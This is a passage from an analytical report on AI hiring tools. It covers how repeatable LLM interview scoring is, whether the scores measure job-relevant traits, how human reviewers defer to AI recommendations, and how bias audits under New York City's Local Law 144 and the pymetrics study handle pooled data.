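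A larger audit, *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), tested only the scoring, without a conversation. Nine language models rated one sample answer to each of ten common interview questions on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The answers came from a popular online guide. The models played interviewers at Google, Meta and Amazon, and rated each answer 10 to 50 times in each set-up, for 4,600 ratings in all.

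The audit measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from chance. An ICC of 1 means no random variation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.75 good. Only GPT-5.4-pro scored above 0.75, with an ICC of 0.85. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.16.

Those figures probably make the models look more erratic than they are. All ten answers came from a guide to answering well, and when answers differ little in quality, even a little randomness produces a low ICC. GPT-5.4-mini had an ICC of only 0.34, even though it gave nearly every answer the same rating. In 62% of the combinations of model, question, company and seniority, the rating never changed.

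The models also gave "Leaning Hire" 77% of the time and never gave "No Hire", so the five-point scale did little to separate applicants. The audit can't show whether the models were unable to use the whole scale or were given no bad answers. Including some terrible answers would have helped to show which.

In its most worrying result, GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers "Leaning Hire" every time. An applicant's result could therefore depend on which model the vendor uses.

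High average reliability can also hide variation that matters to individuals. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), which covers written tests, DeepSeek had an almost perfect ICC of 0.992 for scores averaged over several runs, but single runs gave an answer exactly the same score only 72% of the time. The differences were tiny, about 0.1 points on average, so they would affect only people close to a cut-off, though an employer with thousands of applicants will have many such people.

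The wording of an answer can also affect the recommendation, though perhaps not often. *When AI Should Not Decide* reworded its synthetic interview answers while trying to keep the substance the same. In an early test, one scoring method gave matching recommendations for 25 of 27 sets of equivalent wordings, and another for 23. In one set, about duplicate orders in a software system, the evaluator advanced one version of the answer and rejected the other two.

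Vendors can reduce random variation by scoring each answer several times and averaging the results. If chance typically moves a score by half a point, averaging four independent runs cuts that to a quarter of a point. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the model makes on every run.

### Does the score measure something the job needs?

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a score measures the quality it is named after. If software scores an applicant's "emotional intelligence", there has to be good reason to think the score reflects emotional intelligence and not, for example, how much the applicant smiled.

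The best-known case is HireVue's facial analysis. *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* (Maurer, 2021) describes how the company's video assessments used algorithms to assign traits and qualities to applicants' facial expressions. HireVue claimed to measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes", according to EPIC (2021), a US privacy group. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue dropped the feature from new assessments in early 2020 and announced this in January 2021. By then the platform had hosted more than 19 million video interviews, though not all of them necessarily involved facial analysis. The company was still using intonation and behaviour, according to WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021).

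HireVue explained that language analysis had improved so much that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value". This is a claim about prediction, not about construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose a company trains a model on ratings by managers who like people who smile. Counting smiles will help predict those ratings, but it won't measure anyone's ability to do the job. If the model can later predict the same ratings well enough from words alone, counting smiles will stop adding value, without anyone having tested whether smiles were related to that ability.

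HireVue also cites an audit by ORCAA, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's firm, which concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA examined one assessment for early-career candidates. Its conclusion is about fairness, and an assessment can treat groups equally without measuring the trait it is meant to measure.

Inferring personality from video raises the same problem. Student developers at Cambridge built a toy version of the kind of model they believe vendors use. One of them, Euan Ong, says in AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022) that these models learn from earlier images of people and often pick up chance links between personality and irrelevant properties of the image, such as its brightness. If brighter lighting can raise an applicant's score for conscientiousness, the score isn't measuring that trait.

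A toy model shows how such a tool can fail, but it doesn't measure how often commercial tools do. Vendors are still responsible for ruling out the failure. At a minimum, a vendor should show that its personality score agrees with established personality tests, that the score stays the same when only the lighting or background changes, and that the trait matters for the job.

#### Models that read words

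A model that reads text is easier to check because researchers can control what the text contains. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, wrote pairs of résumés for 186 real job adverts. In some pairs, one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus extra ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate 96% of the time, and larger and newer models generally did better. In other pairs, the candidates were equally qualified and the models should have declined to choose, but they often picked one.

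This is decent evidence that a good model can match a résumé to an advert. It doesn't show that the applicant the model picks would be better at the job, since the advert may list the wrong requirements.

Some models fail even to match résumés to jobs, and a model that gives every résumé a similar score can look fair. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested the free versions of eight AI platforms on résumés that were identical except for the name. Grok's fast model seemed largely unbiased. Webster then submitted résumés for jobs they didn't fit. For a human resources manager's job, Grok's model gave a human resources résumé 92 out of 100, a bank call-centre manager's résumé 92, and a finance manager's 89. ChatGPT's fast model gave the same three résumés 83, 61 and 24.

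A model that gives nearly everyone the same high score will treat men and women alike, because it hardly assesses anybody. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". Webster also gave the models a waiter's résumé filled with financial jargon, including a line about overhearing conversations on working capital. The jargon almost entirely determined Grok's ratings. ChatGPT called the résumé a "clever and humorous attempt" and gave it a very low score.

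The tests used free chatbots from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how Grok or ChatGPT would perform now. Grok did give different scores to stronger and weaker candidates when they applied for jobs in their own field.

Keyword matching may also explain why, in Privacy International's research, CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advert beat the researchers' own CVs on both platforms, even though one of the ChatGPT CVs listed education as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". Talenteria said it doesn't deliberately favour AI-written CVs, but that a CV tailored to the advert's wording may look like a closer match.

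Scores may also depend on more than keywords. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models favoured résumés they had generated over those written by humans or other models, even with content quality held constant. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. An applicant who reads out a chatbot's answers in an interview might gain a similar advantage, but both of these findings are about résumés.

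#### Real interview answers

The most direct evidence on interviews comes from university admissions. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) used 1,001 answers in which applicants to healthcare courses described how they would handle situations such as consoling a grieving friend. Human assessors had rated each answer from 1 to 7 on soft skills such as empathy. Models then rated the transcripts, and the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

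The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached 0.62. GPT-5 reached 0.43 with the same instructions, though the researchers had developed them on an earlier Llama model. Agreement was lowest on the most complicated scenario, which involved a vulnerable person, an impatient employee and other customers.

For soft skills, 0.62 is respectable, particularly since the assessors had watched the videos and the models had only transcripts. Huynh and colleagues describe it as comparable to human experts, but the human figures they use for comparison come from school essays, so it isn't clear how closely two assessors would have agreed on these interviews. A model can also agree with assessors by learning to give high scores to the same qualities they do, whether or not those qualities make someone a good nurse.

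Agreement also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for scores. On the grieving-friend question, it rose from 0.36 to 0.53 when they cleaned up the transcript and then had a model score each skill separately. Scoring skills separately fits the older advice to split judgements into parts. The size of the improvement also means that two vendors using the same model can produce scores of very different quality.

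### Who chose what counts as a good answer?

Suppose a score is repeatable and relevant. Someone still had to decide which relevant things matter most.

In an invented example, an employer hiring customer support staff asks applicants about a time they dealt with an angry customer. Ana refunded the customer on the spot, went over her refund limit, and told her manager afterwards. Ben apologised, explained the refund policy, and passed the complaint to his manager, who approved the refund two days later. The software rates both answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria. A small shop whose staff often work alone gives initiative 60% of the weight and the other two criteria 20% each. A bank gives the 60% weight to following procedure instead.

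| | Initiative | Following procedure | Clarity | Shop's score | Bank's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Ana scores higher at the shop and Ben scores higher at the bank, though both rubrics are reasonable and the software applies each without error. A smaller difference in weights can also reverse the result. With clarity kept at 20%, Ben leads by 3.8 to 3.7 if initiative gets 50%, but Ana leads by 3.85 to 3.7 if it gets 55%. Few managers could explain why 55% is the right weight for initiative rather than 50%.

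The wording of a rubric involves similar choices. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) used a model to score interview answers with a rubric that reserves the top mark for someone who demonstrates a skill "accurately, consistently, independently". An applicant who credits her team may lose marks for independence, which might make sense when hiring a technician who works night shifts alone, but less sense when hiring a nurse.

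Often nobody at the employer makes these choices deliberately. Talenteria used to start from broad default criteria such as experience, skills and education, but it now extracts more specific ones from the job description. A job description written in a hurry can therefore determine how applicants are scored. When Privacy International added a requirement on Manatal for proficiency in any one of six languages, including English, the legal officer's match rose from 60% to 70%, even though the CV didn't list any languages. The software may have given credit for a CV written in English, but Manatal didn't explain the increase.

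In another of the group's tests, an applicant answered a question on Talenteria about which programming languages they knew. The expected answer listed five. The applicant named three of those, plus Rust and SQL, and got one star out of four. Deciding whether the list means "all of these" or "languages like these" requires a judgement about the job. Talenteria said it intends such questions for strict requirements like a work permit, which is sensible, but this guidance wasn't on the set-up page during the trial.

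An employer also has to decide how to treat what an applicant didn't mention. A person who describes fixing a fault but not testing the fix may well have tested it. *When AI Should Not Decide* compared several decision rules on the same 216 synthetic answers. A rule that averaged numerical scores, and put middling averages on hold, gave a definite recommendation for 71% of them. A rule that sorted evidence into positive, negative and missing did so for 93%. The rest needed further assessment. Many hiring systems have no option for further assessment, so an applicant who ran out of time can end up with the same result as one who gave a bad answer.

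The form of the output can change the judgement. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran 210 résumés through four models and asked for each judgement in six forms. Numerical scores generally tracked changes in qualifications better than a plain pass or fail. When the models compared two candidates directly, the order of the résumés affected which one they picked. Names associated with different races or castes made little or no difference.

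#### Can software remove race and gender?

The best-known philosophical attack on neutrality is *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, by the Cambridge researchers Drage and Mackereth (2022). They examine vendors' claims that removing race and gender lets their tools assess people objectively and makes hiring fairer. They argue that race and gender aren't separate items that a developer can delete. Drage describes them as "systems of power that shape how we move through the world" (University of Cambridge, *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous*). Mackereth adds that the attributes people think of as essential in a good employee are themselves bound up with gender and race (TechHQ, *New study says AI recruitment tools don't solve interview bias*).

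If people have learned to hear confidence in the way certain men talk, for example, a model that scores confidence will favour those men even if it is given no data on gender.

According to the Living Library's *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, a digest of their paper, Drage and Mackereth also argue that sorting people by character has a racialised history, and that a supposedly neutral assessment hides the observer's power over the person observed. They add that the tools help create the "ideal candidate" they are supposed to find, by building associations between words and people's bodies. Drage and Mackereth wrote mainly about video and personality tools, but their argument about attributes applies equally well to a language model scoring a transcript.

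A vendor could accept most of this and reasonably reply that recruiters' ideas about good employees also reflect assumptions about race and gender, and are much harder to inspect than a written rubric. An employer can debate a rubric and change it for every applicant at once. On this view, a score doesn't have to be neutral, only fairer than the judgement it replaces. Researchers can start to test whether it is by having software and recruiters score the same interviews, as Avery and colleagues did.

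This reply seems right, though limited. Drage and Mackereth give good reasons to distrust the word "objective", but those reasons apply to all hiring and don't show that software does worse than people. However, anyone who gives this reply has abandoned the claim that Drage and Mackereth set out to attack. The reply also works only if someone outside the vendor can see the criteria and how the software combines them, and at micro1, for example, the method of combining skill ratings is a trade secret.

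### Does a human reviewer correct the score?

Vendors usually respond to worries about scores by saying that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on whether this helps. The experiment used résumés rather than interviews, and the researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias.

The 528 participants, recruited online in the US, acted as résumé screeners for one of 16 jobs. They had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified: two were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and served as an attention check. Choosing three of the four suitable candidates meant taking two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often White candidates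 were in the majority. The table covers the better-paid jobs.

| AI recommendation | Participants who chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% |
| White candidates about 74% of the time | 75% |
| White candidates only | 90% |
| White candidates about 26% of the time | 25% |
| Non-White candidates only | 9% |

People who chose without AI recommendations showed no preference between White and non-White candidates. With a moderately biased AI, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, and they resisted only slightly when the bias was total. Even people who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were 45% less likely to favour White candidates when it recommended only non-White ones. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% against the usual stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons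 was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

The experiment may overstate how much experienced recruiters would defer. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and the good candidates were equally qualified by design, so participants could use the AI's advice as a tie-breaker without choosing a weaker candidate. A reviewer might well overrule a score that put a weak applicant above a strong one. PSG's recruiters, who saw no AI score, gave less weight to AI-led interviews than to their own, which suggests they did not trust machines blindly. But many applicants near a cut-off are close to equal, so a biased tie-breaker does damage there. Each participant also saw only a few shortlists, and people can miss a bias in five applicants that would be obvious across a thousand. The researchers' Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in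 hiring decisions*, concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people judged pretrial defendants with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions. But *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) found that one model reduced reviewers' gender bias while another seemed to induce it. The effect of adding a human reviewer varies, so an employer needs to test the reviewer and the software together.

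#### What would make review real?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out several conditions for human review. Reviewers must know that they may overrule the system, and their training should include cases where it is known to be wrong. Overruling it must not hurt their careers, which can easily happen if managers judge them on how many applicants they process. When they decide, reviewers also need to see what drove the score, the system's confidence level and its limits.

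The design of the software can limit a recruiter's ability to correct a score. When Privacy International tested Talenteria, recruiters could watch the recording and move an applicant to another folder, but they couldn't change the score. A colleague who opened the file later would see an accepted applicant with a low score and might assume someone had made a mistake. Talenteria has since added an override, but the AI's score still comes first, and everyone who reads the file starts from it.

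Reviewers also have to look at applicants with low scores. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of a system that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100. The main risk it identifies is that the system rates applicants as less suitable than they are. A reviewer who reads only the top of the list will miss those applicants. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, saw this in practice. Its report *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?* describes a tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage. The tension was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people.

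About 6,400 people completed micro1's interview for one junior job. Spending just five minutes on each transcript would take around 530 hours, more than six times the 82 hours that Aka and colleagues estimate for recruiters' work. An employer that bought the software to save time won't do that, and would have little reason to keep the software if it did.

As a quicker compromise, a recruiter could read 200 transcripts, chosen at random from those of the roughly 6,100 people who completed the interview and failed, and rate each one before seeing the AI's score. At five minutes each, this would take about 17 hours. If 5% of the rejections were wrong, the recruiter could expect to find about ten of them, which would suggest some 300 in total, more than the 287 people who passed. The employer would then know that it had to fix the scoring or lower the pass mark. Sampling wouldn't help most of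 the wrongly rejected applicants unless the employer rescored everyone.

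## Can a bias audit show that a screening tool is fair?

In a *bias audit*, or adverse impact audit, an auditor takes the records of a tool that employers have already used and checks whether it passed applicants of any race or sex at a much lower rate than others. The aim is to find differences between groups, not the individual mistakes a recruiter might find by rereading rejected transcripts. A bias audit normally uses real applicants and their results, unlike experimental audits of language models, which use applications that researchers have written or altered.

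### How an auditor does the sums

The auditor first decides which applications to count together, then works out each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If a ratio is below 0.8, the next step is to check whether the gap could be chance. The usual test is:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate for both groups combined. If the tool treated the groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Auditors who follow US guidance look for both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap.

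The choice of which applications to count together can decide the result. Suppose one tool screens for two jobs:

| | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Lower group's impact ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.86 (white) | 1.5 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 (Black) | 4.3 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.83 (Black) | 2.0 |

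When the jobs are pooled, the tool passes because its ratio of 0.83 is above 0.8. But in job B, Black applicants get through at half the rate of white applicants, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The tool's high pass rate in job A doesn't help people who wanted job B.

Pooling can also make a tool look more biased than it is. Suppose a tool passes 80% of applicants for job C and 20% for job D, whatever their race. If 20 Black applicants apply for C and 80 for D, 32 of the 100 pass. If 80 white applicants apply for C and 20 for D, 68 of the 100 pass. The pooled ratio is 0.47, even though both groups pass at the same rate within each job.

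That is a strong reason to audit each job separately, but jobs with few applicants are hard to audit. If job B had only ten applicants from each group, and three Black and six white applicants passed, the ratio would still be 0.50, but z would be only 1.3, which is too low for the auditor to rule out chance.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford-led study mentioned earlier, provides the best evidence on pooling. It uses the records of pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

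pymetrics did not interview anyone. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trained a model to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications fell short. The researchers treat that as a rejection, since a position received about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters couldn't read them all.

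An earlier analysis by pymetrics pooled the data from all positions and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled the data, but they did find some when they tested positions separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
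| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions with enough recorded data to test, not of all 1,746. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320.

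Summaries of the study have sometimes misreported these numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) says that 26% of Black *applicants* applied to positions where the system discriminated against their group. But 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications, and the share of applicants is higher. "Discriminated" also overstates the paper's finding of adverse impact, which under US law can justify an investigation but doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law.

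Testing hundreds of positions will flag a few by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less. The correction lowered the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to a more cautious 10.6%.

Adverse impact against Black applicants varied by field, appearing in about 17% of computing and mathematical positions but 3% of those in sales. Adverse impact by gender was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

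pymetrics says that it tries to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers, in a study the company funded, confirmed that it had done so for the seven models they inspected. Adverse impact appeared anyway. One possible reason is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from the people whose data the vendor used to check the model, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

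#### How much weight can it bear?

The study examined real hiring on a very large scale, and the researchers' agreement with pymetrics gave the company no veto over the findings. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

The study has three limits. The tool scored games, so its error rates can't be applied to interviews. The data end in 2022, before AI interviewers built on today's language models. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could choose whether to let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this hides some adverse impact, since positions with too few recorded answers dropped out of the analysis. That seems likely, though people who state their race may also differ from those who don't,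 and nobody knows whether that would raise or lower the ratios.

The four-fifths rule, a US guideline, is also a slightly odd test for these applicants. Only 16% were recorded as living in the United States, though the country is missing for more than half, and the most common city was London.

The lesson about pooling doesn't depend on any of this, because it follows from arithmetic. It applies to any vendor that sells an interview score to many employers and reports one set of ratios for all of them.

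### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor, its tool can also shut the same person out of many jobs. Impact ratios won't reveal this, because they compare protected groups, not groups such as people who do badly at reaction-time games.

Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days. If she applied to a second employer in that time, the vendor ran that employer's model on the same results. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies sharing a model could have the same results scored the same way twice. Few applicants were scored twice by the same model. More often, different models weighed their game results in similar ways.

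Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The second figure has attracted more attention but is much less reliable, because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions and 4% of them is about 20 people, whereas more than 35,000 applied to four.

To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers calculated how often people would be rejected everywhere if the decisions for each position were independent. That chance is the positions' rejection rates multiplied together. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions (0.418⁴) would be rejected from all four, compared with the 10% observed. This comparison is rough, because people who send many applications may aim for more selective jobs. But the researchers used the actual rejection rates of the positions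 each person applied to, and the observed rate was still significantly higher for every number of applications.

Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same calculation on an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. As far as anyone can tell, those companies mostly did not share a vendor, and applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. Among fictitious applicants matched to two applications, 58.2% heard back from neither, compared with a predicted 57.7%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra rejections may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

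I would be more cautious than that about the comparison.

The fictitious résumés were designed to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ in strength, and a weak one will tend to be rejected even by employers that have nothing in common. The experiment therefore can't show how often independent employers would all reject the same real person. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects the finding. Reusing one set of game results for 330 days very probably adds to the problem, but nobody knows by how much.

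The researchers also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none was rejected by all of them. But when the researchers simulated people applying somewhat more widely than they really had, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

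AI interviews may be less prone to this because an applicant usually gives each employer fresh answers, and one bad interview needn't affect the others. But a speech recogniser that mistranscribes her words because of her accent would do so for every employer that uses it.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers tools that produce a prediction or classification and substantially assist or replace human discretion, including at the screening stage. A tool whose interview scores decide who goes forward should be covered, but a voice agent like PSG's, which only asks the questions, probably wouldn't be.

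The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor examine it no more than a year before using it
- publish a summary with the data source, the selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown
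- tell applicants who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand, and say which qualities the tool will assess.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law requires no specific action in response to the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. *The Rules of the City of New York* illustrates the audit method with an invented "culture fit" score that gives white applicants an impact ratio of 0.58. Local Law 144 would only require an employer with that result to publish it.

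For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers set their cut-off there. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an interview and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1, meaning the rates are equal. If the employer advances only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio is 0.33, but the published audit wouldn't show this difference.

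The guidance also allows the kind of pooling that hid the problem at pymetrics. An auditor may combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different types of job. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. In the city's worked example, a vendor combines data from multiple employers and gets a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. The vendor in the two-job example could likewise publish a ratio of 0.83 without mentioning job B. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require results for each position instead.

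### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 and found that only 18 had posted one. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. The researchers call this "null compliance".

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. (Two of the six authors work for the ACLU, which has brought complaints against interview vendors, but the team published its data and code.)

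Just over half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together.

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more people than it was known for. The researchers worked out that if *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *b* of them passed, and *x* other applicants have no recorded race, the group's true selection rate lies between b / (a + x) and (b + x) / (a + x). For example, suppose 50 of 100 known Black applicants passed and the white rate is 60%, a ratio of 0.83. With another 100 applicants of unknown race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and the ratio from 0.42 to 1.25.

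On that worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is very unlikely, since it puts every unknown person in one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty, yet some vendors present these audits as showing that their tools are free of bias. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

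Some audits hardly examined the tool. The law allows "test data" when there are too few real records, and DCWP has set no requirements for that data. One auditor used a random number generator to score fake applicants. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted bias audits of HireVue interview tools that appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. The audits may well have pooled data from several employers, which the rules would allow. But a JetBlue applicant who looks up the company's audit can't tell how much of it concerns JetBlue.

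### Enforcement

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The post also reports that operators correctly routed three of the staff's 12 test calls to the city's complaint line.

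DCWP had received only two complaints in two years, which may reflect applicants' lack of information rather than a lack of problems. DCWP asks people to give the name and type of the tool, which applicants won't know if the employer never disclosed it. Applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them at all, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore tend to miss the employers that disclose least.

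Enforcement may be getting stricter. DCWP has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and has become more aggressive under its new commissioner, though that describes its work in general. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they would have the same gaps unless the rules on pooling, test data and medians change.

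### People and qualities the ratios leave out

Even a careful audit of a single job, with everyone's race on record, would miss some of what applicants mean by fairness.

A bias audit misses applicants who drop out before the tool assesses them. Under Local Law 144, the audit covers only people the tool assessed, so it leaves out someone who saw the invitation to a one-way interview and didn't go ahead. Bommasani and colleagues also removed applications without a score. Counting everyone invited can change the result from a pass to a fail, as it did for women under human scoring in Avery and colleagues' experiment. Employers already know whom they invited, so this gap would be easy to close.

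Bias against disabled applicants is harder to audit. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to examine it, and many applicants won't disclose a disability to an employer. Even if they did, the samples would often be too small. Suppose 20 deaf applicants take an interview and 8 pass, compared with 600 of 1,000 hearing applicants. The impact ratio is 0.67, but the difference isn't statistically significant (z = 1.8). Combining all disabled applicants would give a bigger sample, but it would mix deaf people with people whose disability has no effect on a spoken interview, and the average could hide a severe problem for deaf applicants. Testing the software directly, for example by measuring its transcription errors on recordings of deaf speakers, is likely to reveal more than waiting for enough results to compare pass rates.

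Impact ratios also don't measure whether the score predicts good work, so a tool that picked applicants by coin toss would usually pass an audit. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei reviewed evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. Bommasani and colleagues had no job performance data, so they can't say whether the people pymetrics turned away would have done the work worse than the people it recommended.

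## How do applicants respond to being interviewed by a machine?

A bias audit counts who passed, but it doesn't measure how applicants felt about the interview, whether they withdrew, or whether they changed their answers because software would be scoring them. Many job seekers say they dislike AI interviews, but most would take one anyway, and some answer a machine differently from how they would answer a person.

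### What job seekers tell pollsters

Greenhouse, which sells a voice AI interviewer, ran two surveys in 2026 of job seekers in the US, UK, Ireland, Germany and Australia. The first, published in May, polled 2,950 active job seekers (Greenhouse, *AI interviews in hiring*, 2026). The second, from October, covered 2,832 job seekers (Human Resources Director, *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation*, 2026). The careers company Careerminds UK surveyed 1,000 full-time workers, who were not necessarily looking for a job, and The Global Recruiter reported the results in November (*AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular*, 2026). Colliander's *42 procent hoppar av när AI:n håller i jobbintervjun* (2026) adds Greenhouse's figures for Germany.

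The share of people who turn AI interviews down ranges from 6% to 42%, and much of that range comes from the question.

| Who answered | What the survey asked (paraphrased) | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| US job seekers | Have you left a hiring process because it included an AI interview? | 38% |
| German job seekers | The same question | 42% |
| German job seekers | Would you refuse an AI interview altogether? | 6% |
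| Job seekers in five countries | Would you withdraw if no conversation with a human were available at first? | 10% |
| UK full-time workers | Would you withdraw if the first interview were with an AI? | 11% |

The first two rows measure whether something has *ever* happened, and active job seekers apply to many employers. At PSG, 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. If a job seeker gets ten invitations to AI interviews and has a 5% chance of walking away from each, the chance that she walks away at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ten invitations is a guess, and real decisions aren't independent of each other, but the calculation shows that a headline figure of 38% is compatible with nearly all applicants accepting any given interview.

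The Global Recruiter reports that almost seven in ten UK workers in a Careerminds survey are uneasy about an AI-led first interview. That figure includes everyone who didn't say they would continue without hesitation, even the 24.5% who said it would depend on the role or the salary. Another 33.4% said they would go ahead but feel uncomfortable, and 11.2% said they would withdraw. Those two groups add up to about 45%, which seems a fairer estimate of unease.

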